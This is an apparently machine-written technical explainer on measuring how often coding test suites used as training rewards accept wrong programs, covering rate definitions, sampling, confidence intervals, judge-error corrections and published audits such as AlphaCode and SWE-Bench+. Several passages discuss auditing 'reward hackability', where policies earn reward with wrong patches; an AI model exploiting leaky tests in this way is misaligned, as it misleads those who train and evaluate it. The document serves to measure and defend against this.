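# Estimating the false-positive rate of a code-reward test suite

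## What counts as a false positive, and the different rates reported under that name

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. For programming tasks, the check is usually a test suite, a fixed set of tests that the model normally cannot see. The model in training (the policy) writes several programs from the same written statement of what the program should do, and each attempt is called a rollout. A harness runs every program on the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones.

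The same scheme applies to real software, where the problem statement is an issue, such as a bug report, and the model's answer is a patch to an existing repository. In SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks, a patch earns 1 only if it makes the previously failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that already passed (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*). Before adding a task to a collection like this, its builders typically check that a reference solution (for repository tasks, the "gold patch") passes and that the unpatched code fails. This check confirms that at least one correct fix can earn the reward, but it doesn't rule out that a wrong fix can earn it too.

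A typical test compares the program's output with the expected output on one input. Most functions have far more possible inputs than any suite can try, and on the untried ones the program may do anything. Suppose a statement asks for a function that returns True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar, and the policy answers with the two lines at the top:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

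assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The program passes all three tests and earns its reward, but it is wrong. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, yet `is_leap(1900)` returns True. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. Three tests is a realistic number. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises.

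Adding randomly chosen tests catches more bugs, but slowly. The leap-year bug shows in only 3 years out of every 400, so a hundred years drawn at random would miss it 47% of the time, while a single test of the year 1900 would catch it. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, warn that in real datasets a high average number of tests can hide problems that have very few, and that several tests may check nearly the same case. As Zhang stresses, a suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time the policy writes it, so the error does not average out over training as random grading noise would.

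### The same problem in program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem before anyone trained language models on test results. In the early 2010s, several tools tried to fix bugs automatically by editing a faulty program until its tests passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from three of these tools. They called a patch "plausible" if it produced correct outputs on the test inputs, and "correct" only if it removed the defect. GenProg, the best known of the tools, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality. Some of the original acceptance tests had checked only that the program exited with code 0, regardless of what it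 printed. The group also built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects, at least as many as any of the three tools.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested repair tools on 998 buggy programs from a beginners' C course. The tools used one test suite per program to build their patches, which were then graded on a second, held-out suite. The median GenProg patch passed every test in the first suite and 75% of those in the second. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

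Until then, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), papers in the field had mostly counted patches that passed the tests. The distinction between plausible and correct also applies to programs written by language models, and it matters more there once training rewards passing the tests.

### Wrong by what standard

A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests, so the number of false positives depends on what counts as wrong. Published audits check programs against the problem statement, the reference solution, or a time limit, and the choice can change the count a great deal.

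The statement is the most natural standard. Zhang and colleagues call a patch correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. In one of their examples, a patch to the data library pandas passes every original test but ignores an argument named `into`. But statements often don't specify every behaviour. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, mention an exercise from HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, where some programs raise an error when given an empty list, while the stricter tests require them to return an empty list. They regard many such edge cases as ambiguous. On repository tasks, the SWE-Gym audit left 37.3% of the distinct passing patches undetermined, neither confirmed as wrong nor labelled correct by both of the models that judged them.

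Comparing a patch with the reference solution removes much of the judgement, since an auditor can run both programs and look for an input where they differ. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, counts a passing patch as an exploit if it behaves differently from the reference. But a patch can still be correct if it differs only in behaviour that the problem statement doesn't specify. In Rajan's sample of 873 test-passing patches from the training data of an open coding agent, 60.7% differed from the reference on some input, and 19.4% differed on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewed the patches in the 19.4% group and judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Anyone quoting a rate based on differences from a reference should therefore say which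 differences counted.

Time limits matter mainly in competitive programming, where a problem statement may allow two seconds and the tests are supposed to include inputs large enough to enforce that limit. If the inputs are too small, a program with the right logic but a very slow algorithm can pass. Li and colleagues call this a "slow positive" and count it separately. On CodeContests, the dataset they built, they judged 4% of the programs they examined to be wrong and 46% to be wrong or slow. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give one reason why test inputs are too small, which is that a language model writing them out directly cannot print a graph with a million vertices. Stroebl and colleagues instead count a program that times out on the stricter tests as an ordinary false positive, with a limit of one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever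 is longer. The same slow program might therefore count as a false positive, a slow positive or a correct answer, depending on the study.

Large studies often cannot apply any of these standards to each program, so they use a bigger test suite instead, which has errors of its own. In one experiment, 2,821 rewarded rollouts passed the MBPP tests but failed a much larger set of extra tests. Zhang reviewed all of them and found that only 47.57% were verifiably wrong code. The other failures had causes such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, mismatched conventions and resource limits.

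### Four different rates

Even with an agreed definition of "wrong", papers report at least four quantities, and more than one is called the "false positive rate".

| Quantity | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | wrong programs that pass | all wrong programs |
| Wrong share of passes | wrong programs that pass | all programs that pass |
| Share of vulnerable tasks | tasks whose suite accepts at least one wrong program the auditors found | all tasks audited |
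| Share of paid reward that goes to wrong programs | rewarded rollouts that are wrong | all rewarded rollouts in a training run |

The **false-positive rate**, in its textbook sense, is the share of wrong programs that a test suite accepts, and Ray (2026) defines it this way in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Wang and colleagues treat a test suite as a classifier and report its true negative rate, the share of wrong programs it rejects, which is one minus the false-positive rate. They also report the true positive rate, the share of correct programs it accepts. They computed both from human contest submissions, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect for each of 10,166 problems. *AetherCode* (2025) defines the same two ratios for its own contest problems. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a true negative rate of 89.35% for enlarged versions of the CodeContests+ suites, so a little over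 one wrong program in ten passes. Measuring the false-positive rate requires programs known to be wrong, including those the suite rejects.

The **wrong share of passes** can be estimated from passing programs alone, so an audit that checks a sample of them yields it directly. Statisticians call it the false discovery rate. Li and colleagues report it as the "false positive rate" for AlphaCode's datasets, and Stroebl and colleagues use the same name for it. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports precision, which is one minus this share.

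The two rates differed in a small experiment by Ray, in which a deliberately buggy checker accepted all 20 candidate programs, 4 correct and 16 wrong. The false-positive rate was 100%, because the checker accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the wrong share of passes was 80%, because 16 of the 20 accepted programs were wrong.

The **share of vulnerable tasks** depends on how hard the auditors looked, since further searching can only add to the wrong programs found. On the same 49 tasks, Rajan got 22.4% with one model searching for wrong patches and 57.8% with a stronger one. This share also tends to be higher than the wrong share of passes. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were false positives, and those false positives were spread across 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, or 52%.

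The **share of reward that goes to wrong programs**, which Zhang calls "FP mass", is the rate that most closely reflects training. It has the same form as the wrong share of passes, but it counts the policy's rollouts each time they earn reward, while the policy is changing. Repeated programs alone can make the two rates differ. Suppose a task yields eight passing rollouts, of which six are copies of one correct program and two are different wrong programs. Two of the three distinct programs are wrong, but only two of the eight rewards go to wrong programs.

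### How the false-positive rate and the wrong share of passes are linked

Let *a* be the share of sampled programs that are correct, *b* the false-positive rate, and *t* the share of correct programs that pass. A fraction 1 − *a* of all samples is wrong, and a fraction *b* of those passes, so wrong passing programs make up (1 − *a*)*b* of everything sampled. (Ray calls this product the exploit rate, which is yet another number in circulation.) Correct passing programs make up *at*. The wrong programs' share of all passes is then

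wrong share of passes = (1 − *a*)*b* / ((1 − *a*)*b* + *at*)

This is Bayes' theorem, the same arithmetic by which an accurate medical test for a rare disease still produces mostly false alarms. Take one suite with *b* = 0.10 and *t* = 0.95, and let three models of different strength write 2,000 programs each:

| Correct programs (*a*) | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that pass | Wrong share of passes |
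|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 of 1,900 | 95 of 100 | 67% |
| 30% | 140 of 1,400 | 570 of 600 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 of 400 | 1,520 of 1,600 | 2.6% |

Every row uses the same tests, and only the model changes. A reader who saw only the last column might still call the suite useless or excellent, depending on the row. The share of passes that are wrong depends on the model and the tasks as well as the tests, so a figure reported without the model's name is of little use for judging the tests.

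Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP, kept those that passed the original tests and ran the larger suites on them. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, and this share had a nearly linear relation to accuracy. They speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same direction even if every model's wrong programs pass the original tests equally often. The formula also helps explain their finding that, when a model resamples until a program passes, the chance that the accepted program is wrong rises with the number of attempts allowed. The tasks still unsolved after many attempts are the hard ones, where *a* is low.

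The formula can also be solved for the false-positive rate, *b*. If a share *p* of all samples passes, a share *w* of the passes is wrong, and the suite rejects no correct program (*t* = 1), then *b* = *wp* / (1 − (1 − *w*)*p*). If 20% of passes are wrong, the false-positive rate is about 12% when 40% of samples pass and 64% when 90% pass. The assumption that *t* = 1 needs checking, because Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject some correct fix in 1,091 of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks whose assertions they judged.

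The value of *b* depends on which wrong programs were collected as well as on the suite, although the formula treats it as a property of the suite alone. Human contest submissions, a small model's blunders and a strong model's near misses may pass at different rates, so a value of *b* measured on one source may not apply to another. *b* also varies between tasks. If it were constant, the share of passes that are wrong should drop steeply on tasks that a model passes often. In the SWE-Gym audit, that share stayed between 19% and 36% at every pass count, from tasks the base model rarely passed to those it always passed. A likely reason is that a model can pass a task often either because it writes correct patches or because the tests accept nearly any patch, and the pass rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

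## Choosing which passing programs to check, and turning the checks into a rate

Finding out how many passing programs are wrong means looking at the programs themselves. A dataset may yield tens of thousands of them, and most auditors can only afford to check a sample. The estimate then takes these steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the test suite.
2. Choose the model that writes the programs, with its prompt and sampling settings.
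3. Sample a set number of programs per task and run the suite on them.
4. Keep the programs that pass and draw a subset.
5. Apply a second check to the subset, such as a human reader, extra tests, a proof or a model judge.
6. Compute the wrong share of passes, with an interval.

### The suite version and the model

Test suites change after release, so a measured rate applies only to the version tested. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests to a set of problems cut the average share of incorrect solutions that pass from 8.27% to 2.11%. Extra tests can only lower this number, because a program that already failed still fails. They can also do harm, since on 134 of 257 problems the generated tests rejected some solutions that had previously counted as correct. The same suite name can also refer to different sets of tests. The official MBPP+ score requires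 a program to pass both the original MBPP tests and the extra ones, but Zhang ran only the extra ones. The original and extra sets have no test in common on 313 of 378 tasks.

Two of the rates move in opposite directions as models get more accurate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original tests. This share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, it rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy. But Stroebl and colleagues had found that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass.

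Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 5% of the time and a strong one 88% of the time, and the suite rejects no correct program. With Iyengar's two rates, 22% of the weak model's passes are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests far more often, but it writes so few of them that they make up little of its passing total.

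An audit meant to describe training should therefore sample from the policy, with the training prompt, temperature and length limit. Iyengar concludes that a check needs re-measuring whenever the generator changes. This applies throughout training, because the policy keeps changing.

### How many programs per task

Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model. On one hard task, only four passed, and none of those failed the extra tests. With no failures among four programs, the true failing share could still be as high as 60%, and with only one program checked, it could be as high as 98%. Zhang later added the training rollouts as samples and found failures on 74 tasks that had looked clean, but the pooled failing share hardly changed, staying at 14.9%. A small sample per task can therefore be enough to estimate the overall rate even when it is far too small to identify which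 tasks are safe.

Rajan saw something similar when a model searched for wrong patches on 49 tasks. Three runs with the same prompt succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but together they succeeded on 35.

Drawing more samples also changes which tasks contribute. A task that the model solves once in 150 attempts is missing from an audit with 8 samples per task but appears in one with 200, and its rare passes are more likely to be wrong. This effect was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama in the resampling experiment by Stroebl and colleagues, who could not explain the difference.

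### Counting rollouts, programs or tasks

Suppose task A yields 90 passing programs, 9 of them wrong, and task B yields 10, 8 of them wrong. Then 17% of all rewarded programs are wrong. An auditor who checks one random pass per task will report 45% on average, the mean of 10% and 80%, because this method gives both tasks equal weight. The auditor can estimate the 17% from one program per task by weighting each verdict by the number of passes its task produced, or by drawing tasks in proportion to their passes.

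The gap can be just as large in real data, as in Zhang's review of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests:

| What counts once | Share verified as wrong |
|---|---|
| Each rollout | 47.57% |
| Each distinct program | 48.77% |
| Each task | 80.8% |

On a typical task most of these failures were real bugs, but on the tasks that contributed the most programs, the failure often had another cause. Removing duplicates made little difference because 2,680 of the 2,821 programs were distinct. When a policy produces more duplicates, checking each distinct program once and counting its verdict as many times as the policy wrote it saves work.

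Leaving out programs that are obviously correct also raises the rate. Rajan's figure of 6.9% wrong fixes comes from 873 patches that differed from the reference solution. Of the 3,973 patches Rajan extracted from that dataset, 280 matched the reference, and counting such patches as correct would lower the rate to about 6.4%. The 873 patches also came from 12 of 123 repositories, and Rajan notes that these 12 were not a random sample. For a later audit of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan sampled 400 rewarded rollouts, one per task, in proportion to each repository's share of all rewarded rollouts.

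### Intervals for small counts

The 4% published for CodeContests corresponds to 2 wrong programs among 50, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. If 14% of a suite's passing programs were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer wrong ones about one time in forty. The usual normal approximation, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −1.4% to 9.4%. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval is a simple alternative that stays between 0 and 1. Rajan uses it for Open-SWE-Traces, where 9 wrong fixes among 384 decided cases give a rate of 2.3%, with an interval from 1.2% to 4.4%.

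Precision improves slowly as more programs are checked. Checking 500 programs instead of 50, and finding 20 wrong, narrows the interval around the 4% estimate only to roughly 2.5% to 6%.

If the auditor finds no wrong programs, the true rate may still be above zero. When *n* programs are checked and none is wrong, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 50 correct programs only rule out rates above 6%. (The upper end of the two-sided interval is slightly higher, at 7%.) Showing that fewer than 1% of passing programs are wrong takes about 300 checks, all of which must find the program correct.

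### Programs from the same task are not independent

These intervals assume that the checked programs are independent. Programs for the same task share a statement and a test suite, so if one wrong program passes, others probably do too. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the problem.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If an audit checks *m* programs on every task, and *r* is the correlation between the verdicts on two programs from the same task, then

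design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

and the number of programs divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. At *r* = 0 the task makes no difference. At *r* = 1 each task's passes are all correct or all wrong, so checking a second one adds nothing. With 20 programs per task and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and 1,000 checked programs are worth about 95 independent ones. If 20% of them are wrong, the honest margin is about 8 percentage points either way, where the naive calculation gives 2.5. Spreading the same 1,000 checks over 200 tasks, five on each, raises the effective number to 333. The most efficient plan is one program on each of 1,000 tasks, weighted as above.

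When tasks contribute very unequal numbers of programs, the formula is only a rough guide, and the usual tool is a cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the programs from each drawn task, and recomputes the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zhang's cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 36.4% to 60.5% around the 47.57% rate. Treating the 2,821 programs as independent would have given about 45.7% to 49.4%. Comparing the two widths implies that the programs provided about as much information as 66 independent ones.

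### Correcting for an imperfect second check

So far we have assumed that the second check is always right, and published audits suggest how much that assumption matters. *TestJack* (2026) describes an auditing system in which one agent writes new tests from the task statement and keeps those that the reference solution passes, and a second agent reviews the findings. According to Rajan, this system refutes 43.5% of the passing runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Rajan's own audit of DeepSWE confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passes, or 0.9%.

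The two audits covered different models and runs, but the decision rule alone can produce gaps this large. Of Rajan's 1,344 patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these (3.5% of all patches) were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed the final 12.

If the error rates of the second check are known, simple algebra removes their effect. Let *w* be the true wrong share of passes. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the check, meaning the share of wrong passing programs that it catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct passing programs that it calls wrong. The share of programs it flags is then

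*o* = *sw* + *f*(1 − *w*)

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on disease screening, adjusts the share of passes flagged to account for the check's own errors. If a check flags 20% of all passes, including 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, the true rate of wrong passes is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 27%. The same check can also overstate the rate. If only 2% of passes were wrong, it would flag 6.1%, and four in five of those flags would be false alarms. For this check, the raw figure is too low when more than 11% of passes are wrong, and too high below that.

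The correction also widens the interval, because *s* and *f* are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to model judges. In the notation used here, their approximate variance for the corrected rate is

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *w*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of programs the judge has checked, *m*₁ the number of known wrong programs used to estimate *s*, and *m*₀ the number of known correct ones used to estimate *f*. In the example above, with 1,000 checked programs, 50 known wrong ones and 100 known correct ones, the 27% comes with a margin of about 10 points. The uncorrected 20% would have carried a margin of 2.5 points and missed the truth entirely. As Lee and colleagues point out, ordinary methods for benchmark error bars, such as those in *Adding Error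 Bars to Evals* (2024), take the judge's labels as true. In their simulations, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction outside programming. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments as similar or dissimilar. On 164 calibration pairs with known labels, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied the correction inside a cluster bootstrap, resampling whole papers and redrawing both error rates each time. It lists as a limitation that the correction assumes the same error rates for every pair. Rajan's published rates for code do not include this correction.

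### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the basic condition that *s* must exceed *f*. When the two are close, the division magnifies every error in the inputs, and the corrected rate can fall below zero or above one.

More often, *s* is unknown. Estimating it requires programs that pass the original suite but are already known to be wrong. Ordinary wrong programs won't work because they include easily caught ones that the original suite would reject. In the running example, the true rate would be 18% if *s* were 0.9 and 43% if *s* were 0.4.

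Running several checks gives an upper bound on the sensitivity of each. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), one coding agent found 589 verified wrong programs among 20,375 accepted submissions, and five agents together found 906. The single agent therefore caught at most 65% of the wrong programs. The real figure is lower if all five missed some, which is likely when checkers tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar reports that for a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark, at least six of eight model judges marked the answer correct.

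Even a carefully measured *s* may not carry over to another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model judge two others' answers to biology questions. The difference *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. An auditor who uses a single calibration set to compare a policy before and after training runs the same risk.

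Error rates can also vary with the task. On a set of hard science questions, Iyengar found that the judges' rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers both varied with task difficulty. Using the same average rates for every task roughly doubled the predicted benefit of extra judging.

### Checking the programs that a cheap check cleared

An auditor can avoid much of this by measuring the quick check's error rates on the same programs being audited. Suppose a model judge flags 400 of 2,000 passing programs, and careful reviewers find that 70% of those, or 280, are wrong. The reviewers also examine a random sample of the 1,600 programs the judge cleared and find 8% wrong, which implies about 128 more wrong programs. The estimated total is then 408 of 2,000, or 20.4%. Counting only the flagged programs would give 14% and miss nearly a third of the wrong ones.

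Most of the reviews belong in the cleared group because it is so large. Reviewing 60 flagged programs and 140 cleared ones gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for a random sample of 200 that ignores the flags. The reviews also show that the judge caught 280 of 408 wrong programs and falsely flagged 120 of 1,592 correct ones. Putting those two rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same 20.4%.

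Published audits often don't review the cleared programs. Of the 873 patches in Rajan's sample, reviewers saw only the 169 that behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the issue. The other 704 count as correct without review, and if 3% of them were wrong, the rate would rise from 6.9% to 9.3%. Zhang reviewed every rewarded program that failed the extra tests, but none that passed both suites.

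Prediction-powered inference (2023) works on the same principle. It starts with the share of all programs that the judge flags, then adds the reviewers' rate minus the judge's rate on a random sample that both have labelled. In the example, a random 200 programs would contain about 40 flagged and 41 wrong ones, so the estimate is 20% plus 0.5%. The PPI++ refinement scales the judge's contribution according to how informative it is. Fiedler explains that if the judge is useless, the estimate uses only the reviewers' labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as the most efficient estimator, which, like the two-stage audit, averages the wrong rates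 of the flagged and cleared groups.

These methods need the labelled programs to be a random sample of the programs under audit. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of wrong programs differs between the labelled set and the rest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as *s* and *f* stay the same. An auditor who can label a random sample of the actual passes should therefore use the two-stage estimate or PPI++, and use Rogan–Gladen only when all the labelled programs come from elsewhere. However, Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

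### Undetermined programs

Some programs cannot be judged correct or wrong because the problem statement is ambiguous, the code will not run outside its original environment, or the reviewers disagree. If *W* of *n* checked programs are wrong and *U* are undetermined, the wrong share lies between *W*/*n*, if all the undetermined programs are correct, and (*W* + *U*)/*n*, if they are all wrong. In the SWE-Gym audit, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined, so the bounds are 26.1% and 63.4%. Dropping the undetermined patches would give 41.6%, but this assumes that they are wrong as often as the others, and there is little reason to expect that of the hardest cases. The bounds do not include sampling error, which an auditor can account for by reporting the lower confidence limit of the lower bound and the upper confidence limit of the upper bound.

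The upper bound depends heavily on which programs count as undetermined. For Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan gives 2.3%, or 4.4% including 8 more cases that only one of two model reviewers called wrong. Another 164 rollouts differed from the reference only on inputs that the issue does not mention, and nobody reviewed them. Counting those as undetermined too would raise the upper bound to 47%. Most of them are probably harmless, but confirming that requires reviewing some of them. Running the same checks on more rollouts would barely change the undetermined share, but carefully reviewing even 30 of the 164, chosen at random, would lower the upper bound sharply if they turned out to be fine.

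## People reading passing programs

The most direct second check is to have a person read a passing program and decide whether it does what the task asks. A reader can interpret an ambiguous task description or see that two different-looking patches have the same effect. But readers miss bugs and disagree with one another, so the audit needs a design that keeps these errors small and measurable.

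### Setting up the reading

Estimating the rate requires a random sample of the passing programs. Readers who pick out suspicious-looking programs will find plenty of bugs, but the share of wrong programs in that selection is little guide to the share among the rest. The auditor should also write down what counts as wrong before anyone starts, including how to treat slow programs and inputs that the problem statement doesn't mention. Otherwise, the readers may judge the last 50 programs by a different standard from the first 50.

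Readers shouldn't know which model wrote a program, because they may look harder at code from a model they distrust. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the readers' false-alarm rate and sensitivity, which the auditor can measure by mixing in passing programs already known to be correct or wrong.

Each verdict of "wrong" should come with a counterexample, an input on which someone has run the program and seen it misbehave. For the leap-year function, that input is the year 1900. The task must allow the input, and the expected output must be right. Both conditions often fail. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* had five agents write tests to break accepted contest submissions. It excluded 1,094 submissions from the count because every input that broke them violated the problem's constraints. One agent produced 729 reproducible failures, and the study withdrew 125 of them after a larger group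 of accepted programs agreed with the flagged program's output. People then reviewed a sample of 203 certified findings and overturned none.

A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but a reader who marks a program "correct" has no comparable evidence and may have stopped looking too early. Requiring counterexamples therefore removes false alarms but not missed bugs, so the measured false-positive rate will tend to be too low.

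Two people should read each program separately and record their verdicts before they talk. Raw agreement flatters them when wrong programs are rare. Two readers who each call a random 5% of programs wrong, without reading anything, will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance. The two careless readers score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

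Double reading also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong programs both readers missed. Suppose the first reader finds 30 wrong programs, the second finds 28, and 21 are on both lists. The first reader caught 21 of the second's 28, or 75%, so the 30 are probably about 75% of a total of 40. Together the readers found 37, so they both missed about 3. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by counting how many marked animals they catch again. The method assumes that the two readers miss programs independently, but both tend to miss subtle bugs, so the true total is usually higher.

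Discussion or a third reader can settle many disagreements, but some programs will stay undetermined. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one audit in which reviewers examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and left 51 uncertain. The paper recommends publishing the decision rules, counterexamples, reviewing process and unresolved cases along with the labels.

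### AlphaCode's audit and its later use

The figures that later papers quote most come from a much simpler audit. Li and colleagues sampled many programs per problem, for problems from three datasets, using a model with 1 billion parameters, small even among the AlphaCode models. In each dataset, they picked 50 problems at random from those the model had solved and read one passing program per problem. They audited one dataset, CodeContests, twice, before and after improving its tests. Another, APPS, is a large collection of problems from coding websites.

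| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Two changes separate the last two rows. Li and colleagues generated extra tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. They also removed problems that still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. Some of the fall from 62% to 4% comes from dropping these poorly tested problems, but the audit doesn't show how much.

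The number of samples also affects the comparison between datasets, because heavier sampling brings in more problems that the model solved only by accident. If the model cannot solve a problem but one in every 100,000 of its programs passes anyway, the problem has a 0.2% chance of being counted as solved with 200 samples, and is nearly certain to be counted with a million. CodeContests had the heaviest sampling of the three, which makes its 4% more impressive. Li and colleagues note that fewer samples and easier problems both tend to lower the rate. The 60% for APPS and the 30% for HumanEval therefore don't show that the APPS tests are twice as likely to pass a wrong program.

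Reading one program per problem also tends to raise the estimate, because hard problems with few passes count as much as easy ones. The 60% is probably higher than the proportion of all the model's passing APPS programs that were wrong, and a stronger model would probably have had an even lower proportion. With only 50 programs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 45% to 74%.

Other papers quoted these results without the conditions. The introduction to *HARDTESTGEN* presents the 60% as the share of programs passing the APPS tests that are wrong, without mentioning the model or the 50 programs. It then gives 46% as the share of passing CodeContests programs that are correct but too slow. AlphaCode's 46% also includes wrong programs, and without them the figure is 42%. The confusion may have started with Li and colleagues, who call the 46% the "slow positive rate" in their appendix.

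The second slip hardly matters, because it affects only 2 of the 50 programs. Leaving out the sample matters more, because readers could easily mistake the 60% for a fixed property of the APPS tests.

### SWE-Bench+

The best-known manual audit of patches to real software is *SWE-Bench+*, by Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024). They read all 251 test-passing patches that GPT-4 had produced, using a tool called SWE-agent, for SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories. Three of them independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue, and the whole group discussed disagreements.

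| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues call the first four groups, which make up 64% of the patches, "suspicious". One of these groups is leaked solutions, but a model that copies the right answer out of the issue has still submitted a correct patch, and the tests should accept it. Only the 78 patches in the other three groups count against the tests. They are 31% of all passes if the leaked solutions are correct, or 46% if the auditor leaves out the leaked tasks.

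The 31% also depends on what counts as wrong. Incorrect fixes alone make 13%, and adding incomplete ones makes 27%. Some of the "incomplete" patches lack edge cases that the gold patch handles, so the written rule needs to cover whether the issue requires those cases. The 9 patches that changed other files are the most doubtful to count as wrong, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 had different code from the developers' patches and some changed different locations.

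One of the paper's own examples shows why a verdict needs a counterexample. A Django issue asked for a way to go through an `OrderedSet` in reverse. The class keeps its elements as the keys of a dictionary. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the gold patch reverses the entire dictionary while the model's patch reverses only its keys, so the outputs are entirely different. But in Python, reversing a dictionary gives only its keys:

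```python
d = {"a": None, "b": None}
list(reversed(d))         # ['b', 'a']
list(reversed(d.keys()))  # ['b', 'a']
```

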